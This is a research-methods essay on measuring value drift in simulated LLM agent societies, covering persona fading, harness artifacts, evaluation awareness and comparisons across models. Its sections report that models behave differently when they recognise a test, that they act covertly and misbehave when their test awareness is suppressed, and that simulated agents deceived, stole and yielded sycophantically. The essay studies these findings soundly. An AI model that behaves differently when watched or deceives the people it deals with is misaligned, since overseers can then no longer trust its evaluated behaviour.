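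Over the rounds of conversation, the characters' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from their documented traits and towards the answers of the model without a persona. The shift was stronger when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they asked the character about itself. Safety behavior also moved towards that of the model without a persona. The characters complied with more harmful requests than it did at first, but refused more of them in later rounds. Without this comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the persona's fading influence for a change in values caused by a hundred rounds of conversation.

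One explanation for persona drift, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes from earlier studies, is that the persona prompt has a fixed length and so carries less weight in the model's calculations as the conversation grows. If so, a villager with a hoarder's persona would become more generous over any 30 days, whatever it experienced, and an unusually generous villager would become less generous. An idle village with the same personas shows how large this change is.

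The slide does not always happen. The characters in *ANIMASK* averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 in their interviews, and their median drift was zero with all six models. Those models were newer, but the stories were also much shorter, with a median of 18 rounds.

A model's default character can also shift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to their assistant character in coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or the model's own awareness. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found marked changes in long coding sessions in 17 of 23 models. An arm without personas therefore needs its own control without the simulated events.

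### Acting out the expected change

An agent can also keep its persona perfectly and still change when the text it reads cues it to. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with personality traits, not values. They gave 11 models 100 personas each. Every persona filled in a questionnaire, experienced one of 11 life events in text (such as marriage, unemployment or retirement), reflected on it and filled in the questionnaire again. The persona prompt stayed in place throughout.

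In a follow-up with eight models, traits moved by an average of 0.100 to 0.237 points on a five-point scale after an event, compared with 0.025 to 0.080 when the personas answered twice without one, so the events caused the change. But this idle control can't remove the model's imitation of how a persona would react, because that imitation begins only when there is an event to react to.

Several results suggest that the agents were following a general script. Traits changed about as often when research on people gives no reason to expect a particular change as when it does. People tend to become less conscientious after retirement, but in every model most of the personas that changed became more conscientious. The changes also varied less between personas than between people, with a standard deviation of typically 0.19 points compared with at least 0.5 in people. These results don't prove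 that the agents were acting, because a real effect of text on a model might not resemble human development either.

Wang and colleagues included an arm that only announced the event and left out the reflection, which is the most useful arm for a village study. Without the reflection, the traits still moved by 0.109 to 0.240 points, almost the same range as with it. A village study could Apply the same test by giving a fresh agent a single note in its memory, saying that the village has rationed water for 30 days. If that note alone lowers the score as much as the whole month does, the quarrels, queues and theft had little effect beyond that of mentioning rationing.

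### Crossing personas with events

To measure how much the persona contributes, the experimenter runs villages under three persona conditions, each with and without rationing. In the first, the agent has no persona. It still needs a name and a place in the village, so the experimenter can follow *ANIMASK*, which removed the character's traits and goals but kept its name, location and factual memories. In the second, the agent has a neutral persona with an occupation and a family but no views about sharing. In the third, the agent plays a villager whose beliefs run against the expected change, such as that water belongs to everyone, especially in a drought. The prompts for the second and third conditions should have the same length and format.

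Suppose the average scores for sharing are:

| Persona | Start | End, ordinary water | End, rationing | Effect of rationing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 66 | 63 | −3 |
| Neutral | 70 | 64 | 58 | −6 |
| Opposed | 86 | 76 | 74 | −2 |

The neutral and opposed villagers' scores both fall by 12 points under rationing. The opposed villagers' scores would have fallen by 10 points even without rationing, as they drift from 86 towards the default in the high sixties. Rationing itself accounts for only 2 points of their drop.

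For the neutral persona compared with none, the interaction is

(58 − 64) − (63 − 66) = −6 − (−3) = −3

Half of the six-point effect thus appears without any persona, and the other half appears only when the model plays a villager. The interaction doesn't show why. The model may be acting out what a villager would do, or the events may affect its answers more when they happen to a character with a home and children. For the opposed persona compared with the neutral one, the interaction is −2 − (−6) = +4, so a firm commitment to sharing removes most of the effect.

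A persona can also mask the effect of experience. *Too Human to Model* (2025) warns that an agent perfectly aligned with its role may stay the same whatever evidence accumulates around it. An experiment with only opposed personas could then find that rationing has no effect, much as committed personas changed how far discussion appeared to move the same model. Ng and colleagues' desert simulation has no arm without personas, so it can't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the experience.

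Detecting an interaction takes more worlds than detecting a simple effect, because an interaction combines the noise of four averages instead of two. If nine worlds per arm are enough to detect a four-point simple effect, a four-point interaction takes 18 per arm, or 108 across the six arms of the full design. A smaller first experiment could leave out the opposed persona.

An agent may follow its persona even when the persona makes little difference to its choices, because the model might have chosen the same way without it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang and colleagues removed the persona at 3,846 decision points and compared the new choice with the original. At about three-quarters of the points they analysed, the model's default choice already fit the persona. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted, while keeping it within its role, at only 7 to 18% of points, depending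 on the model. A persona opposed to the model's defaults is useful because following it requires choices the model would not make by default.

### The same events in someone else's life

In a second test, the experimenter keeps the persona but rewrites Maria's record of the month so that everything happened to a woman in another village. The experimenter then gives the record to a fresh copy of Maria and asks for Maria's own views on sharing. If her score falls as far as before, reading about a shortage is enough to lower it, regardless of who went through it.

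Rewriting a prompt in the third person can change a model's answers by itself. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a dilemma in which an android can obtain vital information only by shooting another android. Gemma 3 chose to shoot in 38.1% of answers when the prompt described the model as the android making the choice, and in 91.5% when that android was someone else. For o3, the same change lowered the figure from 87.3% to 50.0%. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) found that moral prompts caused larger political shifts when they used the third person (5.37 on average, against 3.67). In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a few models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair when the situations happened to someone else.

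Each telling therefore needs its own event-free baseline. Suppose four copies of Maria, all with the tank nearly empty, give these scores:

| Whose month | Memories of rationing | Memories of an ordinary month | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's | 58 | 63 | −5 |
| Another woman's | 62 | 65 | −3 |

Only two points depend on the shortage being Maria's own. The rationed copies differ by four points, but two of those also appear between the ordinary months, so they come from the way the story is told.

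An agent may treat a memory as its own even when the memory is written in the third person. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) found that models treated a partner's priorities as their own although the memory named the owner. Those models shared internal processing states, not written notes, so the result may not apply to a simulated village. An experimenter can check by asking a separate copy of the agent who suffered the shortage. The test has failed if the copy answers "I did".

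A variant tests the acting theory directly. A copy of the model without Maria's persona reads her story and predicts how she would answer the probe. If it predicts 58, the model can produce the whole change without playing Maria. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models played the author of a post and judged whether a reply changed their view. They differed widely in how easily they were persuaded. As outside observers of the same exchanges, they all tended to predict that the author would not be persuaded. This counts against a simple version of the acting theory, in which an agent changes exactly as much as the model would predict for someone else.

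### Questions outside the fiction

In the last test, the experimenter removes the persona, keeps the memory and asks for the model's own views. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a case in which the persona was removed by accident. Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The harness had supplied Paul's persona only at the start of a session, so on every later turn the model received the full conversation history but no persona.

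Fraile Navarro reproduced this with automated check-in messages followed by a message from a person. Without the persona prompt, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, for example by treating the person's message as meant for somebody else. With the prompt on every turn, none of 20 did. Adding the prompt back mid-conversation brought Paul back in all five attempts. So a history full of Paul's words was not always enough to keep the model in the role.

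Normal behaviour also doesn't reveal which character is answering. After some agents had apparently recovered, Fraile Navarro asked them who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had the prompt. The experiment tested identity, not values, but a value study should ask a separate copy of each agent the same question. An agent's answer about sharing counts as out of role only if its copy no longer answers as Maria.

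The village experiment needs at least two copies of the agent without the persona, one with memories of rationing and one with memories of an ordinary month. If they score 65 and 66, the effect of the memories has shrunk from five points to one. Before attributing that change to the persona, the experimenter has to check that nothing else changed. The same memories had less effect in the exchange when the tank was full, so also leaving the nearly empty tank out of the question could itself reduce the effect. It is safer to remove the persona first, keep the scene, and change the wording of the question in a separate step. Restoring the persona should then bring back the full five points.

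### Whether a shift inside the role counts

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* argues that it makes little practical difference whether a shift in values belongs to the model or only to the role it is playing. Companies will have agents assess insurance claims, shortlist job applicants and draft budgets in a role. If hard work changes how an agent in that role treats a claimant, the claimant is affected whether or not the attitude is genuine. The paper is answering an objection to its own results, that Claude is a character in a story the model writes, and an overworked character complains because overworked people in stories do. On this view, a shift that disappears outside the role was never value drift.

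There may also be no way to test the model outside of any role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the default assistant is itself a loosely defined fictional character, assembled from the training data. On that view, when Maria's persona is removed, another character who has read Maria's diary answers the question. A smaller effect would then show that the shift belongs to Maria's role, but not that the assistant's answers reflect the model's real values.

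The role-play view would be more plausible if the shift vanished without the persona, a one-line announcement of rationing produced the same scores as the whole month, and the villagers' choices stayed the same. There would be more reason to take the shift seriously if villagers with lower scores also gave away less water when giving required a sacrifice. The evidence would be stronger still if villagers with the same memories also showed the shift in a different job, such as dividing grain between two other villages.

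The limited evidence on choices favours the role-play view. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, changes in traits barely predicted changes in decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105. In *ANIMASK*, how well a character expressed its traits in interviews did not predict how much its persona changed its actions. The overwork study measured stated attitudes and left shirking and sabotage for later work. None of these experiments tracked values through a long simulated life and then tested them in choices that required giving something up, so the practical argument remains open.

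A shift confined to the role still counts as value drift under the definition used here, so the two sides disagree about how far the result extends. If an agent will only ever assess claims, its choices in that role are the ones that matter. To show that rationing changed what the model favours more generally, researchers would need to remove Maria's name, family and village from the prompt and still find the shift.

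## Finding artifacts of the simulation harness

The software that runs the village (the harness) may cause a fall in support for sharing, even one that remains when the persona is removed. An artifact is a result that one harness produces and an equally reasonable harness would not. *MICROVERSE*, the desert simulation, is a good case to study because Ng and colleagues published their prompts and scoring rules and listed many faults in their own work.

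### What the desert agents changed

The main desert experiment is a pilot with 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent loses one, two or three units of water per step, depending on the condition. Ng and colleagues ran each condition with three seeds, for a total of nine runs of up to 300 steps each. Each agent's identity profile includes a list of moral boundaries, such as "I will not kill a child", and the measure of drift compares the agent's first list with its latest one.

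Over the nine runs, agents added 111 boundaries. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Scarcity also seemed to affect whether agents changed their boundaries. With the first seed, nine agents changed theirs at the lowest water cost and four did at each of the higher costs.

The harness, rather than the simulated experience, could explain why agents living in the desert appear more honest with themselves and why agents facing severe scarcity appear to have more stable identities.

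### The parts of a harness and their tests

The table is ordered by how information moves through a harness, from the report of an event to the final score. Each test changes one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Part | False drift it can create | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Event reports | Loaded wording suggests a moral, and the answers follow it | Report the same events in neutral words |
| Action rules | The harness records a failed or unreadable action as a selfish one | Change the default action |
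| Memory retrieval | Dramatic memories crowd out ordinary ones | Give every memory the same importance score |
| Summaries | A summary adds a judgement that later prompts repeat | Summarise the same record without judgements |
| Reflection prompt | A question about change invites the agent to report one | Ask about plans instead, on the same schedule |
| Context limit | The persona prompt drops out and the default character returns | Put the persona in every prompt |
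| Deaths | The survivors differ from the original group | Revive agents that run out of water |
| Scoring | The scorer counts new wording as new values | Score the same answers by another method |

### Events and rules

Ye and colleagues measured how wording affected cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma. They kept the points the same and described the choices in standard game terms, in terms of fairness and exploitation, or in terms of risk. Cooperation rates differed between wordings by up to 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but by at most 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the experimenter has to run this test on the model in the study.

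Changes with no moral content can also affect the results. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that minor rewording and even extra whitespace altered simulated opinion dynamics. The village therefore needs another version of the events, with different wording but the same loaded tone. If that version moves the score as much as the neutral one does, the tone isn't the cause.

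In the desert simulation, every agent reads in its system prompt that there isn't enough water for everyone who needs it, whatever the water cost. This includes agents in the control condition, so comparing the three water costs can't show the effect of that statement alone.

Rules for handling failed actions are easy to overlook. In Ye and colleagues' game, the harness records a defection if a reply is still unreadable after one retry, so a rise in formatting errors would look like a decline in cooperation. Counting these default defections in each arm would reveal the problem.

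The desert's trading rule may also have affected how agents described themselves. A trade succeeds only if two agents on neighbouring cells submit matching offers in the same step, and messages take a step to arrive. In one run, a water trader called Hale rewrote its identity five times without completing a trade, and ended up describing itself as "capable of self-deception". The model may have written in a character flaw to explain failures that the awkward trading rule caused. Ng and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so with a run in which one agent can simply accept another's offer.

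### Memory and reflection

Each desert agent scores the importance of its own memories on a scale that the system prompt defines. A trade offer gets 5, a genuine moral choice 7, a broken promise 8, and betraying or upholding a central value 10. The scores determine when the agent reflects and which memories it sees when it does, so an agent that has spent most of its time walking can end up reflecting mostly on moral crises.

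*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this step by giving negative memories higher importance scores than the original Smallville design would, while keeping the rest of the architecture the same. The village test instead equalises the scores and keeps the reflection schedule fixed.

A summary can include judgements that weren't in the original material, as with the summary that rated each conversation's effect on an agent's values. Layout alone seems to matter less. When Ye and colleagues presented a game's history as a table or a narrative, with or without statistics, GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by at most 6.2 points, and the other three models showed no clear change.

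The desert's reflection message never mentions self-deception, but asking a model to compare its original and current profiles can easily prompt it to write about honesty with itself. Ng and colleagues add that the model's post-training may make such language more likely. In their separate study of reflection thresholds, revisions fell from five to two to one as the threshold rose, and the average first revision moved from step 19 to 27 to 35.

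Researchers can test the message directly by sending it to many copies of an agent, along with a selection of dull memories. If a fifth of the copies revise their identities after reading about empty cells and uneventful walks, the message itself produces revisions at that rate.

Ng and colleagues propose withholding the original profile during reflection. The profile should stay in the ordinary prompts so that the persona doesn't fade. A harness that drops the oldest text at the context limit can lose the persona prompt. Villagers who quarrel over water write more and reach the limit sooner, so the prompt could be lost in the rationed village but not in the idle one. Limiting how much history agents can see can also affect their behaviour. In a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues varied the amount of recent history shown to agents, and in three of four models this changed how strongly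 agents interacted with others of similar opinions.

### Deaths

Deaths can create apparent drift even if no agent changes. Suppose ten of the twenty villagers score 90 for sharing and ten score 50, an average of 70. If eight of the generous villagers and two of the others die, the survivors average

(2 × 90 + 8 × 50) / 10 = 58

This reproduces the village's entire 12-point fall. The error is called survivorship bias.

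Comparing each survivor with its own first score removes this error, since the average change in the example is zero. But the agents that died may have been the ones the shortage was changing most. In six of the nine desert runs, Hale died before reflecting, so it couldn't revise its identity. Early deaths are a likely reason fewer agents changed at the higher water costs.

Survival also differed between characters. Mire, a ruthless character with no moral boundaries at the start, survived four of its nine runs, while the helpful characters survived about 5% of theirs. An average over survivors would therefore give Mire extra weight. Mire is only one character, so this difference doesn't show that ruthlessness helps agents survive.

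The experimenter can compare all the agents on a day before the first death, but this misses later drift. Alternatively, reviving agents that run out of water keeps the group complete for the whole month. The prompt should still describe death as permanent so that the threat stays the same, though neighbours may notice when a dead agent returns.

If neither is possible, the experimenter can calculate how much the missing scores could matter. With ten of twenty villagers dead and the survivors averaging 58, the whole village's average would be 29 if all the dead had scored 0 and 79 if they had all scored 100. That range includes the starting score of 70, so the experimenter can't conclude from the final scores alone that the village's average fell.

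### Scoring

In the run with the first seed and the lowest water cost, the seven ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, which could be mistaken for moral improvement. When Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protect others, the gain fell to one. One character, Mire, had added five boundaries, but four concerned Mire itself or had no moral content.

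The smaller figure is also uncertain. The classifier counts a boundary as protecting others if it contains a cue such as "people", "harm" or "betray", and otherwise labels it self-directed or non-moral. A water engineer called Kael has the boundary "I will not poison or sabotage a well" from the start, and it gets the second label unless a researcher corrects it by hand. Ng and colleagues labelled about 50 lines while developing the rules, and no independent raters have checked the classifier.

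A language model can replace the keywords, but the result may then depend on the choice of model. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) had six models judge whether the instructions in each of 576 simulation studies steered the agents unnecessarily. GPT-5.6-Terra cleared 28% of the studies and Gemini-3.7-Flash cleared 73%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' agreement with the human judgments ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

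The village's scorer should therefore receive the answers in random order, with no sign of their date or arm, and a different scorer should score them again. Ju and colleagues' method adds a check with known answers, in which a model expresses a numerical opinion as text and then converts the text back into a number. Nothing happens to the agent in between, so any difference between the two numbers is measurement error.

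### Faults between runs and missing controls

The desert pilot's database could also still be saving records from one condition while the harness was setting up the next, a fault that would not be visible in any prompt. Ng and colleagues added a reset before the threshold study and also recommend separate databases. Running the same condition many times in pairs would test for such leaks, because without a leak the second run of each pair should not differ systematically from the first.

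The pilot recorded identities mainly when agents revised them, while the threshold study recorded them every five steps. This limits any comparison of timing between the two.

Ng and colleagues say that several controls are still missing:

- agents without personas, to show which revisions the model and the setting produce by themselves
- a world with abundant water, or an idle one
- a reflection prompt that leaves out the original profile
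- different framings of the desert story
- more seeds and other base models
- independent people to code the boundaries
- questions outside the desert, and a comparison of revisions with actions

Until someone runs these, the 27 boundaries about self-deception describe what the agents wrote, but not why they wrote it.

### Artifacts that survive subtraction

Using the same harness in the rationed and idle villages removes an artifact only if its effect is the same in both. Let e be the effect of rationing, h the artifact's effect in both villages, and k its additional effect under rationing. Ignoring other causes, the rationed village drifts by e + h + k and the idle one by h. Subtraction gives

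(e + h + k) − h = e + k

The constant part, h, disappears, but k remains and looks like an effect of rationing.

Suppose the reflection prompt lowers the score for sharing by one point each time, whatever the agent remembers. Idle villagers reflect four times in the month, but rationed villagers have more important memories and reflect seven times. Replacing the prompt with a neutral one gives:

| Reflection prompt | Idle village | Rationed village | Effect of rationing |
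|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 58 | −6 |
| Neutral | 68 | 65 | −3 |

Half of the six-point effect depends on the original prompt. The same can happen with other artifacts, because a shortage also brings more dramatic memories, longer quarrels and more deaths. Interaction between agents can then enlarge the difference, as it did for persona format in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Whether a harness setting is an artifact depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Ye and colleagues propose an audit in which researchers state their claim, then sort the harness's settings by whether they represent a meaningful condition. How often villagers reflect might be meaningful, in which case a result that depends on it holds only for agents that reflect that often. Writing the persona as prose or as a list is not a meaningful difference, so a result that depends on it is an artifact of the implementation.

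### A second harness

Changing one part of the harness at a time finds only the artifacts that someone suspects. It can also miss artifacts caused by a combination of parts, and testing every combination of eight parts with two versions each would take 2⁸ = 256 harnesses. Having another team build a harness independently changes all the parts at once. The team receives the same characters, schedule of events, base model and value probe, and writes its own prompts, memory system and code.

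If rationing lowers the score by six points in one harness and five in the other, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of either. If the second harness shows no effect, the experimenters can move parts from one to the other, starting with the reflection prompt, until they find which part causes the difference. Two teams that copy Smallville's importance scores and reflection questions will share any artifacts these create, so the second team should not see the first one's code or prompts. It should also add its own value probe, because a fault in the shared probe would affect both harnesses.

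*The PIMMUR Principles* shows that rebuilding a simulation can change its results. In one published study, the prompt instructed agents to display confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed a fake news story fell from 56% to 33%. A rebuilt version of another study, on how friendship networks grow, produced much the same pattern as the original. These rebuilds are less independent than a second harness should be, because the reviewers designed them to correct faults they had already identified.

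If two harnesses produce the same result with the same base model, the model could still be the cause. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* distinguishes design faults, which researchers can correct, from limits of the language models themselves. A second harness can expose only design faults, because the model stays the same.

### Agents that recognise a test

Two different harnesses can also both look like experiments to a model. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six models read the instructions of the reviewed studies and identified the study's purpose in 65% of cases. The rate was 25% for open-ended agent societies, the group most like the village, but that group had only ten studies. The researchers asked the models to guess the purpose, and a model that can work it out when asked may not take it into account while playing a villager.

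An agent that recognises it is in a study of scarcity might give harsh answers because it thinks the experimenter expects them, or generous answers to look good. Recognition could therefore exaggerate an effect or hide it.

Some experiments suggest that agents behave differently when they recognize the theory being tested. One of the rebuilt simulations tested a theory that groups of three settle into balanced patterns of friends and enemies. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% when the agents had varied profiles, learned about relationships through conversation and could no longer easily identify the theory. When the changes were broken down by step, conversation alone made almost no difference, varied profiles lowered the share by 14 points, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26. That 26-point drop is close to the total fall, so it probably includes the 14 points from the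 profiles, which would leave about 12 for hiding the theory.

Other evidence concerns safety rather than social behaviour. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), QwQ-32B carried out the task in 16% of responses classed as aware of a test and 39% of the others. The aware responses came more often from hypothetical scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a more direct test by Anthropic, which adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress statements that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

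Results are mixed on whether recognizing a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test in models' reasoning changed how often they acted covertly. In another experiment, with open models, the same kind of edit had little or no effect on the answers. None of these experiments measured value drift, so they show only that recognizing a test can change answers in some models and settings.

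Researchers can search the transcripts for remarks about a test, exclude the agents that made them, and recalculate the effect. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this when comparing hints from users with hints from software tools. The filter removed 2.7% of the transcripts in one group and 0.9% in the other, and no model's difference between the groups shrank by more than 0.002.

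Such a filter misses agents that recognise a test without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to tell test questions from ordinary conversations. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign of recognition, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies contained one. The signal may partly reflect the different style of test questions, but a transcript with no sign of recognition is still weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the test.

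Removing cues may work better than filtering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the model's recognition of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, and disappeared when the experimenters removed instructions for the model to think about its own thinking. The desert's system prompt assures the agent that nothing in the desert is a test it must pass in a particular way. That sentence could suggest a test, which would be easy to check with a run that omits it.

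*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls recognition the blind spot of any behavioural measure, and its method measures recognition without removing it. In a village study, the experimenter can at least ask separate copies of the agents in both arms what they think is going on, to see whether one arm is more suspicious. The experimenter can also rerun both villages after telling the agents that they are in a simulation for studying values. If rationing lowers the score by six points when the agents aren't told and by one point when they are, the effect depends heavily on what they believe about their situation.

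## Running the same experience on different base models

Repeating the experiment on other base models can reveal a quirk of the original model, which a second harness can't do. If rationing lowers support for sharing in every model tested, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. If it does so in only some, the effect depends on the model. For example, overwork made only Claude Sonnet 4.5 more supportive of unions, and discussion narrowed opinions in only some of six models.

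Agreement between models does not prove that the events caused the shift. All the villages share a harness, so one leading reflection prompt could lower every model's scores. The models also learned from much of the same text, and they share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The design-effect formula that applies to villagers in one world gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), so these three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

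Choosing less similar base models helps make their results more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models together were worth 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. These figures are about errors of judgement, and nobody has measured how strongly models share a tendency to drift.

### The model-by-event interaction

The experimenter runs rationed and ordinary villages on each model, with several worlds in every combination. Suppose the averages are:

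| Model | Start | End, ordinary water | End, rationing | Effect of rationing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 | 58 | −6 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| C | 70 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

After rationing, model B's villagers score 16 points higher than model A's, which could suggest that B withstands hardship better. But B's villagers also score 16 points higher with ordinary water, and rationing lowers both models by six. The quantity to report is the model-by-event interaction, which is the difference between the two effects:

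(74 − 80) − (58 − 64) = −6 + 6 = 0

Models A and C, by contrast, both fall from 70 to 58 under rationing, so a before-and-after study would show no difference between them. But Model C falls just as far with ordinary water, so the effect of rationing is 0 for C and −6 for A, and the interaction is 0 − (−6) = +6.

Testing each model separately is a common mistake when comparing how models respond. Suppose each combination of model and condition has nine worlds with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that each effect has a standard error of 1.4. An effect of −4 in one model is then significant (p = 0.005) and an effect of −2 in another is not (p = 0.16). But the difference between the effects is only two points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the models may well respond alike. Detecting a six-point interaction with 80% power takes eight worlds per combination, or 32 for two models. More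 worlds make the estimate for each model more precise, but support for a claim about language models in general depends on how many models are tested and how varied they are.

### Five societies in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models over a longer period than most such studies. All six researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes the simulation platform. They put ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 possible actions, from voting on laws to burning down buildings. Agents die when their energy runs out, and they need credits to recharge.

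Five such worlds ran for 15 days with the same roles, starting resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence, arson and deception. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table counts punches, thefts and arson as violations.

| Model | Alive at the end, own world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
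| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. The Gemini agents all survived but committed 683 crimes, according to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The Grok agents were all dead within four days. Fortune (2026) reports that the GPT-5-mini world lasted seven days, with two crimes recorded. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived.

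The ranking depends on what the researchers count. When Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's records, they confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude world, more than in any other. Most came from agents who begged for credits while claiming to have none.

The researchers ran each configuration several times but don't say how many, and all their figures come from one representative run per world. They report that the broad outcome was the same each time. If so, chance probably doesn't explain why one society died out while another kept all its members. The violation rates are much less certain, because a model's effect can't be separated from chance in a single run. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead plotted the spread between several runs of each condition in a community of 25 agents.

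Grok's violation rate was about a tenth as high in the mixed world as in the Grok-only world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained it, and call such changes "normative drift". But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, so the comparison is also between three roles and ten, and between a full run and a society that collapsed in four days. Even agents on the same model in the same world differed more than tenfold, as the mixed world's three Gemini agents had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6. Rotating the models through the roles over many mixed worlds would show how much the violation rate depends on the model and how much on the role.

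The single-model worlds differed in more than the model's weights. Each agent's prompt named the model that powered it, which could lead the agent to act out that model's reputation. Each model also ran with its company's default temperature and context window.

The study had no value probe and didn't compare worlds with and without a particular event, so it can't show whether an event's effect on values differs between models. It does show that societies on different models can behave very differently, though the researchers make no causal claims about the models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found that cooperation levels differed markedly between model families.

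### One saved memory for several models

Agents in live worlds have different experiences even if they start from the same conditions. Claude's agents lived through 15 days without a crime, while Gemini's lived through hundreds of crimes, so a difference in their final values could come from the model or from the history it produced. The experimenter can hold the history constant by saving one agent's memory and giving it to several models.

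Suppose models A and B are both given saved memories from two villages run on model A, one rationed and one ordinary, and every prompt shows a nearly empty tank. Model A scores 58 with the memories of rationing and 63 with the ordinary ones. Model B scores 76 and 77. Rationing lowered B's score by six points in its own live villages, but the memories of rationing from A's village lower it by only one. The larger drop in B's live villages may have come from quarrels that A's villagers never had, or B may respond less to notes that another model wrote. Giving both models the memories from B's villages as well would help distinguish these explanations.

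*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this full exchange between two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model condensed 48 invented histories into notes, then answered questions using its own notes and the other model's. The study measured the accuracy of the answers, not the models' values.

| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
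|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen scores almost ten points higher than Llama when each model reads only its own notes, but swapping the notes shows that the advantage comes from the notes and not from how well Qwen uses them. Replacing Llama's notes with Qwen's raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, while changing the reader from Llama to Qwen lowered it by 2.0. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%.

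When the two models instead filled in records with a fixed structure, swapping which model wrote them changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. The engine's log of events is therefore the safest thing to share for a village. A villager's reflections also carry the habits of the model that wrote them, so they need the full exchange.

A memory may also affect a model less just because it came from another model. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own. Every model should get the same fixed list of notes, as with exchanges between villagers.

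### Pretrained-only models

A pretrained-only model has learned to continue text but hasn't had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Companies that release open-weight models often publish both versions. Comparing the two versions can show whether a model's response to rationing depends on post-training, for example on a habit of answering helpfully or cautiously.

The two versions are likely to start from different values, as models A and B did, so the effects of the events matter more than the final scores. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tested which values models favoured when two social roles conflicted. In family dilemmas, OLMo-2 favoured benevolence in 37% of cases before post-training and 83% after.

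In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) compared how 30 open models yield to a user's pressure, using 741 saved stages from their training. In each test, they wrote a moral verdict into the model's earlier reply and then had the user disagree. In a control version, the user made a neutral remark instead. The control mattered because OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 46% after the neutral remark alone.

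After subtracting the control, Huang and Cai found that most of the models already yielded before post-training. Between the pretrained-only and finished versions, yielding changed by a median of 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 points during pretraining, soon after the developers added instruction data. A model without post-training may therefore have been trained on many examples of an assistant at work, so the experimenter should check its training data.

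Two versions of a model can also have the same average score but respond differently to individual questions. For the six finished models that Huang and Cai examined most closely, the pretrained-only version's behavior was a weak predictor of which questions the finished model would yield on. A village study should compare the two versions question by question, as well as on the total score.

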